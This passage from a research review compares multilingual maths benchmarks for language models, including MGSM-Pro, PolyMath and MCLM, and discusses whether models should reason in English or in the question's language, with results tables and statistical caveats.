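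Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had native speakers of 11 languages assess 179 model answers without seeing the labels given by the judge, Claude Sonnet 5. The questions came from mGSM-Symbolic, another multilingual version of GSM-Symbolic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the speakers agreed with the judge at 0.93 on whether an answer was right, but at 0.09 on whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. This second category was usable, because another group of native speakers agreed with the first group at 0.66. When Beesetty gave the judge the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64. A judge's error counts can thus depend heavily on how its instructions are worded.

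Enevoldsen and colleagues traced errors without a judge, using a program that searched each response for the input numbers, the intermediate results and the final answer. Models did better in high-resource languages at all three stages, and the advantage was more than twice as large for the final answer as for the input numbers. This supports the view that language difficulties carry over into the reasoning, as many of the linguistic errors in MGSM-Pro seem to do. The method can't show which step caused a wrong answer, since an early misreading also spoils every later step.

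### Does the language of the reasoning matter?

MGSM-Pro's main results come from models reasoning in English. Xu and colleagues also told DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason in the language of the question, and changing the numbers lowered their scores by about as much. Averaged over the nine languages, DeepSeek V3 dropped 6.3 points under both instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped 12.7 points when told to reason in English and 13.4 when told to use the question's language.

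On the new numbers, native reasoning was significantly less accurate in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba for both models, by 2 to 4 points (McNemar's test, 1,240 pairs of answers per language). The differences were not significant in English, Chinese or Twi, and in Twi the models did poorly under both instructions.

The 1,240 pairs are five versions of each of 248 problems, but the test treats them as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are. The English scores give a rough measure of the noise, because the models reason in English under both instructions. Those scores differed by 0.9 points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences in the four African languages are larger, at 2 to 4 points, and all are losses, so the effect is probably real, though small.

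### How much of the drop comes from the test?

The effect of new numbers on scores differs between versions of the test. If models had only memorised the original answers, new numbers should lower scores about equally in any sound version. Five models have English results on both MGSM-Pro and Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, without exemplars and with extended reasoning off.

| Model | MGSM-Pro, originals | MGSM-Pro, new names and numbers | Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers |
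|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5 | 66.5 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.7 | 75.8 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 80.2 | 96.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1 | 86.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.4 | 92.0 | 97.9 |

Gemma 3 4B scored 88.0% on the original questions in Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, so its score fell by 1 point with new values there, compared with 19 points in MGSM-Pro. Across all the models and languages that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested, accuracy was an average of 3.14 points lower on new versions of the questions. The drop ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian, but it was unrelated to how much text is available in a language. The two projects cover different languages, and none of the 15 in Multilingual GSM-Symbolic has as little text available as Twi or Igbo, but this can't explain why the projects' results differ in English.

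The most likely explanation is that MGSM-Pro's new numbers make the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately kept their numbers close to the originals, and Enevoldsen and colleagues built on Mirzadeh's templates. In MGSM-Pro, GPT-5.4 found arithmetic errors in 14.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's English answers, which is nearly all of the 17% that were wrong. Faulty questions could explain only a small part of the drop, because Gemini 3.0 Flash still solved 95.3% of the English problems with new numbers. So MGSM-Pro's results are better evidence that some models calculate unreliably than that they had memorised the test.

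Limiting extended reasoning makes such mistakes more likely. The five models whose reasoning couldn't be turned off, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 4 to 7 points lower when the numbers were changed. The other 13 dropped by between 3 points (Qwen 3 32B) and 23 (Gemma 2 27B). The results are weak evidence of how well these models do with their full reasoning, which many people use for maths.

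Xu and colleagues tested only GPT-OSS 20B with solved examples in the prompt, and the examples recovered part of its loss. Eight of them raised its average by 0.8 points on the original problems, 2.3 points on problems with new numbers, and 5.2 points on problems with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence.

MGSM-Pro very likely still contains MGSM's faulty translations. The team told its annotators not to change the wording of the original translations, so the corrections in MGSM-Rev2 are missing. The scores also suggest that the errors remain. GPT-5 got 89.9% on MGSM-Pro's French originals, almost exactly the 90.0% that Peter and colleagues had measured on the uncorrected French questions, and Gemini 3.0 Pro did better on the Swahili originals (97.6%) than on the French ones (90.7%). Models tend to fail a mistranslated problem in the original and in every new version, so these errors have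 little effect on the drop in accuracy when names and numbers change, but they distort comparisons between languages.

A translation error in a template also appears in every question made from it. Beesetty found an example in two mGSM-Symbolic questions about what share of some puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese versions leave out the fact that one owner's 702 puppies are spotted, so the text supports an answer of 11%, but the expected answer is 89%. All twelve models he tested scored zero on both questions in both languages. Comparing the numbers in the translations with those in the English doesn't reveal this error, because the translations still include every number.

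### Fresh problems in 14 languages

Researchers can make templates without starting from an existing test. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) translates the templates for 94 reasoning tasks, including algebra, logic puzzles and games, from the English collection Reasoning Gym. For each task, one program generates problems and another checks the answers. The same random starting number gives the same problem in all 14 languages, and a setting controls the difficulty, so researchers can make as many parallel problems as they need.

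Claude Sonnet 4 produced the first translations. Two native speakers per language then checked samples in ten languages, but nobody checked the Bengali, Telugu or Swahili translations. Some English sentences were hard to turn into templates because other languages form plurals differently, so the team rewrote "3 tigers" as "tiger: 3". It left out ten tasks. In one, the model turns one English word into another letter by letter, which may be impossible in some languages. The collection's GSM-Symbolic task was also left out because it has too many parts, so the test has no multilingual counterpart to MGSM's school problems.

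Every model received the same 50 problems per task in each language and tried each problem eight times. The table gives average accuracy at an easy setting.

| Model | English | German | Korean | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.2 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 28.4 | 30.3 | 25.9 | 23.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 54.2 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 42.3 | 40.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49.2 | 47.1 | 36.7 | 40.6 | 41.2 |

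Dobler and colleagues write that English consistently gets the highest scores, but Qwen 3 1.7B and Qwen 3 8B both scored higher in German than in English (46.3% against 45.7% for the 8B model). The best model scored far below the maximum. At a harder setting, Qwen 3 14B scored 36.2% in English and 28.7% in Swahili. Both scores fell, and the gap between them shrank from 13.3 points to 7.5. PaLM's direct answers on MGSM showed the same pattern.

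Some of the gap comes from answers given in the wrong language. The Qwen 3 models usually reasoned in English even when the question was in another language, and they sometimes answered "green" to a German question that required "grün". The checking program marked these answers wrong although the models had solved the problems.

Generating new problems prevents a model from memorising particular answers, but it can still learn the templates. Dobler and colleagues released their templates partly as training material. A model trained on these 94 tasks in Telugu would score higher on new versions of them, but would not necessarily reason better about anything else in Telugu.

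## How do models do on harder mathematics in many languages?

Once the best models could solve nearly every MGSM problem, researchers moved on to exam and competition problems. Three tests from 2025, PolyMath, MCLM and MMATH, contain such problems in 10 to 55 languages. The language gap on school problems has almost closed for the strongest models, and these tests can show whether it is wider on harder ones.

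### How PolyMath sorts and translates its problems

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 500 problems in English for *PolyMath*, 125 at each of four levels of difficulty. With versions in 17 other languages, the test has 9,000 items. People with a strong background in mathematics chose each problem's level, and two more experts confirmed it.

| Level | Kind of problem | Main sources | Words as a share of the text |
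|---|---|---|---|
| Low | school word problems | MGSM | 97% |
| Medium | exams, university exercises, easier competitions | China's university entrance exam | 44% |
| High | competitions with a qualifying round | AIME (United States), CNMO (China) | 56% |
| Top | Olympiads and advanced research topics | Olympiad shortlists, Putnam, Humanity's Last Exam | 55% |

The last column gives the share of a problem's text that remains after removing the formulas. Formulas look the same in every language, so a model reads less Korean or Telugu in a Medium problem than in a school word problem.

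For the Low level, the team took translations in ten languages from MGSM and in four more from another test. GPT-4o drafted the other translations. An expert listed the mathematical terms that had to be translated correctly, and language specialists then corrected the drafts at about eight problems an hour. They found content errors in 15% to 20% of the Swahili drafts and in fewer than 2% of the French ones. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because native speakers checked the Swahili and non-native specialists checked the French.

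Each question ends with an instruction to put the final answer in a box. A program compares the boxed answer with the reference answer, which may be a number, an expression, an interval or a set. In a sample that people checked, the program's precision was above 98%. Models with extended reasoning tried each problem 16 times, and their score is the average.

### A score that counts hard problems more

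PolyMath's overall score gives each level twice the weight of the one below. If *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the accuracies from Low to Top, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{a_1+2a_2+4a_3+8a_4}{15}$$

In English, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning scored 97.6%, 76.8%, 66.4% and 40.0% on the four levels. Weighting these levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives an overall score of 55.8, compared with a plain average of 70.2. A model that solved every school problem and nothing else would score 6.7.

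The weights help distinguish models that perform similarly on easy problems. Averaged over the 18 languages, GPT-4.5 solved 91.5% of the Low problems and Qwen3-235B 92.5%, but their overall scores were 26.9 and 54.6. But more than half of the score depends on 125 very hard problems, so a change in the score may not reflect what happened at the other levels.

### Does the gap grow with difficulty?

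The table shows accuracy by level for four models. The high-resource group is German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, and the low-resource group is Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Only Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, a smaller Alibaba model, used extended reasoning.

| Model | Languages | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | English | 97.6 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 40.0 |
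| Qwen3-235B | high-resource | 91.7 | 76.7 | 63.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | low-resource | 89.4 | 74.6 | 61.6 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | English | 96.0 | 73.6 | 62.4 | 36.8 |
| QwQ-32B | high-resource | 89.7 | 70.0 | 56.1 | 32.0 |
| QwQ-32B | low-resource | 82.0 | 62.2 | 46.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | English | 96.8 | 42.4 | 34.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | high-resource | 89.7 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | low-resource | 89.8 | 39.2 | 25.0 | 12.2 |
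| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 96.8 | 32.0 | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | high-resource | 59.5 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | low-resource | 60.8 | 12.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The percentage-point gap between English and the low-resource group doesn't grow steadily with difficulty for any of the four models. Qwen3-235B's gap was 8.2 points at the Low level and 2.2 at the Top level. QwQ-32B's moved between about 10 and 16 points without a trend, and Llama's fell from 36.0 to 8.0. Llama's gap shrank mostly because it scored only 12.0% in English at the Top level.

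Harder problems widened the relative gap between English and the low-resource group for models that were already struggling with the maths. Llama's accuracy in the low-resource group was 63% of its English accuracy at the Low level and 33% at the Top level. For GPT-4.5 the figure fell from 93% to 66%, while for Qwen3-235B it stayed above 90%.

Part of the gap at the Low level comes from MGSM's faulty translations. PolyMath includes them because it appeared in April 2025, seven months before Peter and colleagues published their corrections. Wang and colleagues had to make new Low-level translations only for Indonesian, Italian and Malay, and Qwen3-235B scored 95% to 96% in these languages. It scored 89% to 90% in German, French and Japanese, which use MGSM's translations, though one would expect a model to understand German at least as well as Malay.

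The scoring may also have lowered some models' results. Llama 3.3 70B solved 84.0% of the Low problems in Malay but 32.8% in Japanese and 26.4% in Arabic. The gap looks more like a failure to put answers in the expected form than a failure at arithmetic, though we can't be sure from the scores alone.

With 125 problems, a score near 40% has a margin of error of almost 9 points, and averaging 16 attempts doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Qwen3-235B's 2-point gap at the Top level is too small to be strong evidence of a difference. QwQ-32B's gaps are more convincing because they are large at all four levels. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) used PolyMath to study language gaps but left out the Top level because the models it tested scored too low there for a meaningful comparison.

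### Size matters more in Swahili than in English

A leaderboard on the test's website, Qwen's *PolyMath*, lists overall scores for 44 models. Qwen built both the test and the top model, which is a reason for some caution about first place. The comparison between Qwen's own models is more informative. These are the scores of the Qwen3 series with extended reasoning:

| Parameters | English | Swahili | Gap |
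|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.6 | 11.0 | 19.6 |
| 4 billion | 47.3 | 24.4 | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 49.3 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| 14 billion | 48.9 | 37.2 | 11.7 |
| 32 billion | 49.0 | 43.7 | 5.3 |
| 235 billion | 55.8 | 50.5 | 5.3 |

Between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the English score rose by less than 2 points and the Swahili score by 19. An evaluator who tested only in English would have concluded that the 4-billion-parameter model was nearly as good as one eight times its size. The gap between English and Swahili narrowed with size in this series, whereas PaLM's had widened with size in 2022.

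Models didn't always score highest in English. Qwen3-235B got its highest score in Portuguese (58.3), and OpenAI's o1 scored 45.1 in Russian and 36.9 in English. Differences like these may be partly noise, because the highest of 18 uncertain scores tends to be inflated by chance.

All these results date from before May 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at hard mathematics, so 40% at the Top level does not reflect what they can do. Newer scores under the same name may not be comparable. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, showed 86.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max on "PolyMATH", but it describes that test as multimodal and lists vision and spatial reasoning among its subjects. PolyMath consists of written problems, so the figure probably belongs to a different test with almost the same name.

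### MCLM and MMATH

MCLM, a benchmark by Son and colleagues, covers more languages than PolyMath but has fewer problems. It has four parts. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation of a model's scores across languages.

| Part | Languages | Problems per language | Source of the non-English text | o3-mini | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-MATH100 | 55 | 100 | GPT-4o | 84.9 ± 2.8 | 70.3 ± 3.7 | 42.3 ± 8.6 |
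| MT-AIME2024 | 55 | 30 | GPT-4o | 45.3 ± 5.4 | 20.2 ± 6.8 | 16.4 ± 6.9 |
| M-IMO | 38 | 22–27 | official translations | 29.8 ± 6.9 | 13.3 ± 5.4 | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| M-MO | 11 | 28–31 | national and regional contests | 51.4 ± 16.9 | 30.8 ± 15.8 | 25.0 ± 19.1 |

The first two parts draw on MATH-500, a set of English competition problems, and on the 2024 AIME, an American contest. A program scores their numerical answers. M-IMO uses problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and M-MO uses problems from contests around the world. Answers in these two parts can be descriptions as well as numbers, so GPT-4o mini grades them.

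On MT-MATH100, the small Qwen model's scores varied much more between languages than chance would explain. With 100 problems and a score of 42%, chance would produce a spread of at most about 5 points, but Son and colleagues measured 8.6. The spreads for o3-mini and GPT-4o mini are no larger than chance could produce. On MT-AIME2024, where each problem is worth 3.3 points, chance could explain the spreads for all three models, so these results can't show whether the gap between languages grows with difficulty. In M-MO, each language has its own problems, so the wide spread there reflects the difficulty of the contests as well as the models' command of the languages.

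Translation errors probably contribute to the spread on MT-MATH100. Son and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's translations preserved the answers and equations, but they didn't have specialists correct the wording in 55 languages. Wang and colleagues had specialists correct PolyMath's translations and found content errors in up to a fifth of GPT-4o's Swahili drafts. If MCLM's translations are about as good, many of its problems in low-resource languages are faulty.

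MMATH, which Luo and colleagues released in 2025, lies between the two in the number of problems per language. According to *LANG* (2026), a reinforcement learning study that uses it as a test, MMATH has 374 problems in 10 languages. Language models translated the problems, and people checked the translations. Of the problems, 311 come from MATH-500, 45 from the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, and 18 from the Chinese contest CNMO. An average over all 374 is therefore a poor measure of performance on the hardest ones. MMATH also records when a model answers in the wrong language.

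The three tests share many of their sources. MCLM and MMATH both contain the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and both draw on MATH-500, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Do repeated attempts and longer reasoning help in every language?

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it tries several times or reasons for longer. Son and colleagues tested three versions of this idea on MCLM:

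- In the first, the model writes two, four or eight complete solutions, and a reward model (a second model trained to grade solutions) picks the best.
- In the second, the reward model intervenes during the work. At every step the main model writes several possible continuations, and the reward model chooses one.
- In the third, called budget forcing, a program controls the length of a single chain of thought. If the model is about to exceed its budget, the program cuts it off and adds "The final answer is". If the model stops early, the program adds "Wait..." so that it carries on.

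They set the budgets so that each method used about the same computing power. For example, eight solutions took about as much as one chain of 8,192 tokens.

Choosing among complete solutions helped models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the easier MT-MATH100. On MT-AIME2024, the smaller model's English score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% and then 36.7% as the number of solutions grew. But averaged over the 55 languages, more solutions made almost no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Son and colleagues suggest that the models rarely write a good solution in most languages, so the reward model usually has no good solution to pick.

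Budget forcing gave a similar result with MR1-1.5B, a small reasoning model trained for the same study. Raising its budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased its MT-AIME2024 score by 20 points in English and by an average of 1.9 points in the other languages. Its scores in Latvian and Romanian fell.

They also asked whether extra computing power leads a model to solve the same problems in every language, which equal average scores don't guarantee. They used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, and treated each language as a rater that marks every problem as solved or unsolved:

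$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here *P̄* is the observed share of agreement between languages and *P̄*ₑ is the share expected by chance, so κ is 1 if the model solves exactly the same problems in every language. On 14 languages of MT-MATH100, the step-by-step method's accuracy rose with the computing budget, but κ showed no clear trend.

The contrast between English and the other languages is based on few problems. A gain of 20 points on MT-AIME2024 means solving six more problems out of 30, and the score for a single language fluctuates more than an average over 54 languages. English versions of the 2024 problems may also have been in the training text. Son and colleagues warn that their models were small and that much larger ones may behave differently.

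Scores on PolyMath's leaderboard support that warning. Qwen tested several of its models with and without extended reasoning, and the table shows how many points each model's overall score gained with it.

| Model | Gain in English | Gain in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.4 | 26.5 |

Only the smallest of these models gained much less in Swahili than in English. The two experiments aren't equivalent, because switching reasoning on is a bigger change than lengthening it, but the unequal benefit that Son and colleagues found looks more like a weakness of small models than a general rule about languages.

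### The same solutions in three forms

Researchers often improve a small model's reasoning by training it on solutions from a larger one. For a model meant to work in Korean, those solutions can be in English or Korean. Earlier studies compared the two, but they often produced the solutions in different ways, so the steps and quality differed as well as the language. *Isolating the Language Shell* (Kwon, Jang and colleagues, November 2026) kept the content of the solutions fixed and changed only their form.

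They had Qwen3-32B solve the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K in English and kept the solutions with correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then translated the questions into Korean, Chinese and German and rewrote every solution in two more forms. One is a full translation, and the other is a mixed form that keeps the reasoning in English but puts people's names and the objects in the problem into the other language. For each language, about 7,200 problems remained with a correct answer in all three forms.

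Kwon and colleagues trained separate copies of two base models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, on each form, always with questions in the target language. They then tested the copies on PolyMath's Low and Medium levels in that language. The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen copies, averaged over two training runs.

| Form of the training solutions | Korean, Low | Korean, Medium | Chinese, Low | Chinese, Medium | German, Low | German, Medium |
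|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.8 | 19.2 | 72.0 | 18.4 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| English | 88.8 | 35.2 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 81.2 | 32.0 |
| Translated | 82.8 | 25.6 | 82.4 | 35.2 | 84.0 | 32.4 |
| Mixed | 85.2 | 40.8 | 86.4 | 44.4 | 82.8 | 34.8 |

All three forms helped a great deal. On Medium problems in Korean and Chinese, the copies trained on translated solutions did clearly worse than the others, by 9 to 15 points. In German the form made no clear difference. It also made no clear difference for Gemma, but Gemma solved only 10% to 14% of the Medium problems after training, so a difference would be hard to see.

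Kwon and colleagues made 36 comparisons between pairs of forms without correcting for multiple comparisons. Five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. All five involved Qwen, and in each the translated form did worse, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With four training runs, the mixed form's lead over the translated one on Korean Medium problems shrank from 15.2 to 9.8 points (95% interval 1.4 to 18.2). In Chinese, the lead shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, and the interval included zero.

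They also checked other explanations for the losses. Gemini had written only the translated solutions, so they had it rewrite the English ones in English, and the Korean Medium score stayed at 35.2%. Translated solutions were longer, but the extra length didn't match the pattern of losses, since it was large in German, where accuracy didn't fall. On a translated MATH-500, the English and mixed forms again beat the translated form by 3 to 5 points in Korean and Chinese.

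On German Medium problems, the copy trained on English solutions scored 32.0% and the copy trained on translated solutions scored 32.4%. The first wrote its reasoning entirely in English, while about 75% of the second's reasoning was in German. A developer who needs explanations that German pupils can read would have to choose the second, even though the two are about equally accurate.

The study shows that the language of the training solutions can affect accuracy even when their content is the same, at least for one model in two languages. All the solutions were originally in English, so the study can't show how well a model would learn from solutions that Korean speakers wrote themselves.

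The loss from translated solutions was larger on harder problems, rising from 6.0 points at the Low level to 9.6 at Medium in Korean, and from 1.6 to 9.2 in Chinese. This qualifies the finding that the gap doesn't grow with difficulty. Copies trained on those solutions reason in the language of the question, but Wang and colleagues found that finished reasoning models often reason in a different one, so they may avoid this loss.

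## Should a model reason in English or in the language of the question?

Many models reason in English before they answer, whatever the language of the question. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Matters* that two of Alibaba's models reasoned in one language and answered in another in more than 90% of the cases they analysed. Researchers disagree about whether a test should accept this.

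On one view, a model should reason in English, because people ask a maths question to get the right answer and English reasoning gives more right answers. The user usually gets the answer in the language of the question anyway. Shi and colleagues recommended English reasoning as a baseline in 2022.

Others favor reasoning in the language of the question because the reasoning is part of what the user receives. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, point out that only people who read English can check English reasoning, which matters most in fields such as medicine. They also argue that a model can lose part of a question's meaning when it switches to English, and that it may recall some knowledge, such as local customs, more easily in the local language.

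One compromise is to let the model reason in English and translate the reasoning for the user. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) objects that machine translation often fails on culturally specific ideas, such as Chinese *guanxi*. This objection matters little for school maths. The case for reasoning in the language of the question also rests on an untested assumption. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that they assume users want reasoning in their own language and trust a model more when they get it.

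The disagreement therefore depends on how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in the language of the question, and on whether the reasoning a user reads has much influence on the answer.

### Choosing the language of the reasoning

The simplest way to choose the language a model reasons in is to put an instruction in the prompt, such as "Bitte denken Sie immer auf Deutsch" ("Please always think in German"). Models often ignore it. Qi and colleagues told a 32-billion-parameter model to reason in French about French questions, and it reasoned in English 97% of the time. When they asked for Japanese reasoning about Japanese questions, it reasoned mostly in Chinese. It almost always followed the instruction in Russian, Bengali and Telugu, so compliance doesn't depend only on how much text exists in a language.

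A forced opening phrase works better. Reasoning models write their chain of thought after a special marker, and researchers can insert the first few words there. The model then tends to continue in the same language. Qi and colleagues used translations of "By request, I will start thinking in German". Tam and colleagues looked for the words each model most often used to begin reasoning in a language, such as "Okay" in English and "Primero" in Spanish. Most users can't do this, because commercial services don't let them write the start of the reasoning. The provider would have to identify the language of each question and add the right phrase.

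Developers can also train a model to reason in the user's language, either on solutions in that language or with reinforcement learning that rewards using it. Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only 100 translated solutions per language. The rate at which it reasoned in the user's language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and to about 80% for Japanese, but its accuracy fell and barely recovered when they used 250 solutions.

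### Measuring compliance

Researchers check compliance by running a language identification program on the chain of thought. Qi and colleagues classify each chain as a whole and report the share of chains in the requested language. Mofakhami and colleagues count a chain as compliant if most of it is in the language of the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, classify each sentence separately. If a question is in German and 60% of the sentences in the chain are too, the chain would count as compliant under a majority rule but as 60% compliant under the sentence rule, so figures from different papers aren't directly comparable.

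Formulas and short lines can cause errors in these programs. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, even English reasoning about English questions was only 94% to 97% compliant, so a few percentage points of apparent failure in any language may be measurement error.

*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* combines accuracy and compliance in one score, called joint accuracy. For *N* questions it is

$$A_{\text{joint}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n R_n$$

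where *L*ₙ is 1 if the model reasoned in the language of question *n* and 0 if not, and *R*ₙ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. The separate averages don't determine this score. If a model gets 70% of the answers right and reasons in the right language 90% of the time, its joint accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 70%.

The final answer can also be in the wrong language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures the language of the reasoning and of the answer separately. In the Chinese part of PolyMath, OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, answered in Chinese 77.6% of the time on Low-level problems but 13.9% on Medium-level ones. People who favour English reasoning can't assume that users will still get answers in their own language.

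### What forcing the language costs

Qi and colleagues built the XReasoning test from MGSM, the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, and GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It has 370 questions in 11 languages. GPT-4o mini translated the AIME and GPQA questions. The researchers compared an instruction alone with a forced opening phrase on six open reasoning models. Four of these are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's solutions. The table gives the results for the two largest models.

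| Model | Test | Compliance, instruction | Compliance, forced phrase | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, forced phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 32B | MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Distilled R1 32B | GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| Distilled R1 32B | AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
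| Skywork-OR1 32B | AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |

The forced phrase reduced accuracy only a little on school problems, but on AIME both models lost about a third of their correct answers. The averages appear to cover every combination of question language and reasoning language, including odd ones such as a Thai question with French reasoning. They measure the effect of making a model leave its preferred language, which isn't quite the same as the effect of making it reason in the language of the question.

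Tam and colleagues measured that loss more directly. They translated MATH-500 into seven languages with Google Translate and forced each model to begin reasoning either in English or in the language of the question. The table shows accuracy for three of their four models.

| Language of the question | Distilled R1 Llama 8B, English | Distilled R1 Llama 8B, native | Qwen3-30B-A3B, English | Qwen3-30B-A3B, native | QwQ-32B, English | QwQ-32B, native |
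|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.8 | 73.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 90.6 |
| Spanish | 80.2 | 46.8 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| Russian | 78.4 | 59.4 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| Japanese | 74.6 | 32.6 | 89.4 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Korean | 69.8 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| Telugu | 42.2 | 16.8 | 87.0 | 68.4 | 84.4 | 65.2 |
| Swahili | 37.0 | 3.8 | 72.4 | 29.6 | 67.8 | 55.6 |

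QwQ-32B lost at most 3 points in the five high-resource languages, which is about what chance could produce with 500 problems, but it lost 19 in Telugu and 12 in Swahili. The distilled Llama model lost 33 points in Spanish, a language with plenty of training text, while QwQ-32B gained a point there. The loss in a high-resource language therefore seems to depend mostly on the model.

Mofakhami and colleagues also forced a phrase on English questions, where Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B reasoned in English anyway, so their results help separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of changing the language. On hard maths the English score fell by only 0.9 points, while the average for the other languages fell by 12.2, so the loss in those languages must come mainly from the change of language. On free writing, however, the phrase lowered the English score from 90.8 to 57.3, and many of the model's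 chains of thought got stuck repeating the same text.

Tam and colleagues also looked for tasks on which native reasoning helps. They conclude that it helps with cultural questions, but their evidence is limited. On a test of customs in many countries, native prompts raised the average score by 1.0 point in Southern Europe and 2.9 in Oceania, with no consistent gain elsewhere. On requests for harmful content, the average success rate of the requests differed by a point or less between native and English reasoning in six of seven languages, but in Russian it was 16.1% with native reasoning and 11.5% with English.

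### Do models reason the same way in every language?

Zhao and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models on MGSM and on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test, in 15 languages. When only instructed to reason in Bengali or Yoruba, no model wrote more than a fifth of its reasoning in that language. A forced phrase raised the Yoruba share to between 73% and 97%, and all eight models then scored lower in Yoruba. Two scored below 10%. Even models that reason badly should get about the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so these two probably often failed to give an answer that the program could read.

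The largest model, a distilled R1 with 70 billion parameters, did better with the forced phrase in most languages. Its average outside English rose from 67.5% to 70.2%, with gains of about 10 points in Spanish, Hindi and Bengali. Making the reasoning readable therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, at least for knowledge questions.

To measure the consistency between two languages, Zhao and colleagues divided the number of questions a model answered correctly in both by the number it answered correctly in at least one. If a model solves 200 problems in German and 210 in English, 180 of them in both, the consistency is 180 / 230, or 78%. Consistency was higher between Indo-European languages, such as English, German and French, than between those and unrelated languages. Accuracy accounts for part of any difference, since a model that solves few problems in one language and many in another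 must have low consistency between them.

One experiment on MGSM swapped chains of thought between languages to test whether errors came from the reasoning or the question. A distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters read a question in one language and the chain it had written for the same question in another, then answered immediately. Its accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese reasoning, while its accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu reasoning, so the Telugu reasoning was evidently much worse than the Chinese.

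Accuracy depended on more than the quality of the reasoning. Swahili chains led to 33% accuracy on English questions and 26% on the Swahili originals. The model usually did better with Swahili and Telugu chains after they were translated into English, although the steps were the same.

### Does the answer follow from the reasoning?

Reasoning in the language of the question lets users check an answer only if the model relies on that reasoning to reach it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this on MGSM with chains written in the language of the question. They changed a number in the last sentence of the chain and asked the model for the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the changed number.

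| Model | English | German | French | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 Qwen 7B | 56 | 57 | 46 | 71 | 59 | 53 |
| Distilled R1 Qwen 32B | 12 | 43 | 46 | 59 | 61 | 60 |
| Distilled R1 Llama 70B | 24 | 26 | 34 | 7 | 56 | 53 |
| Qwen 32B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

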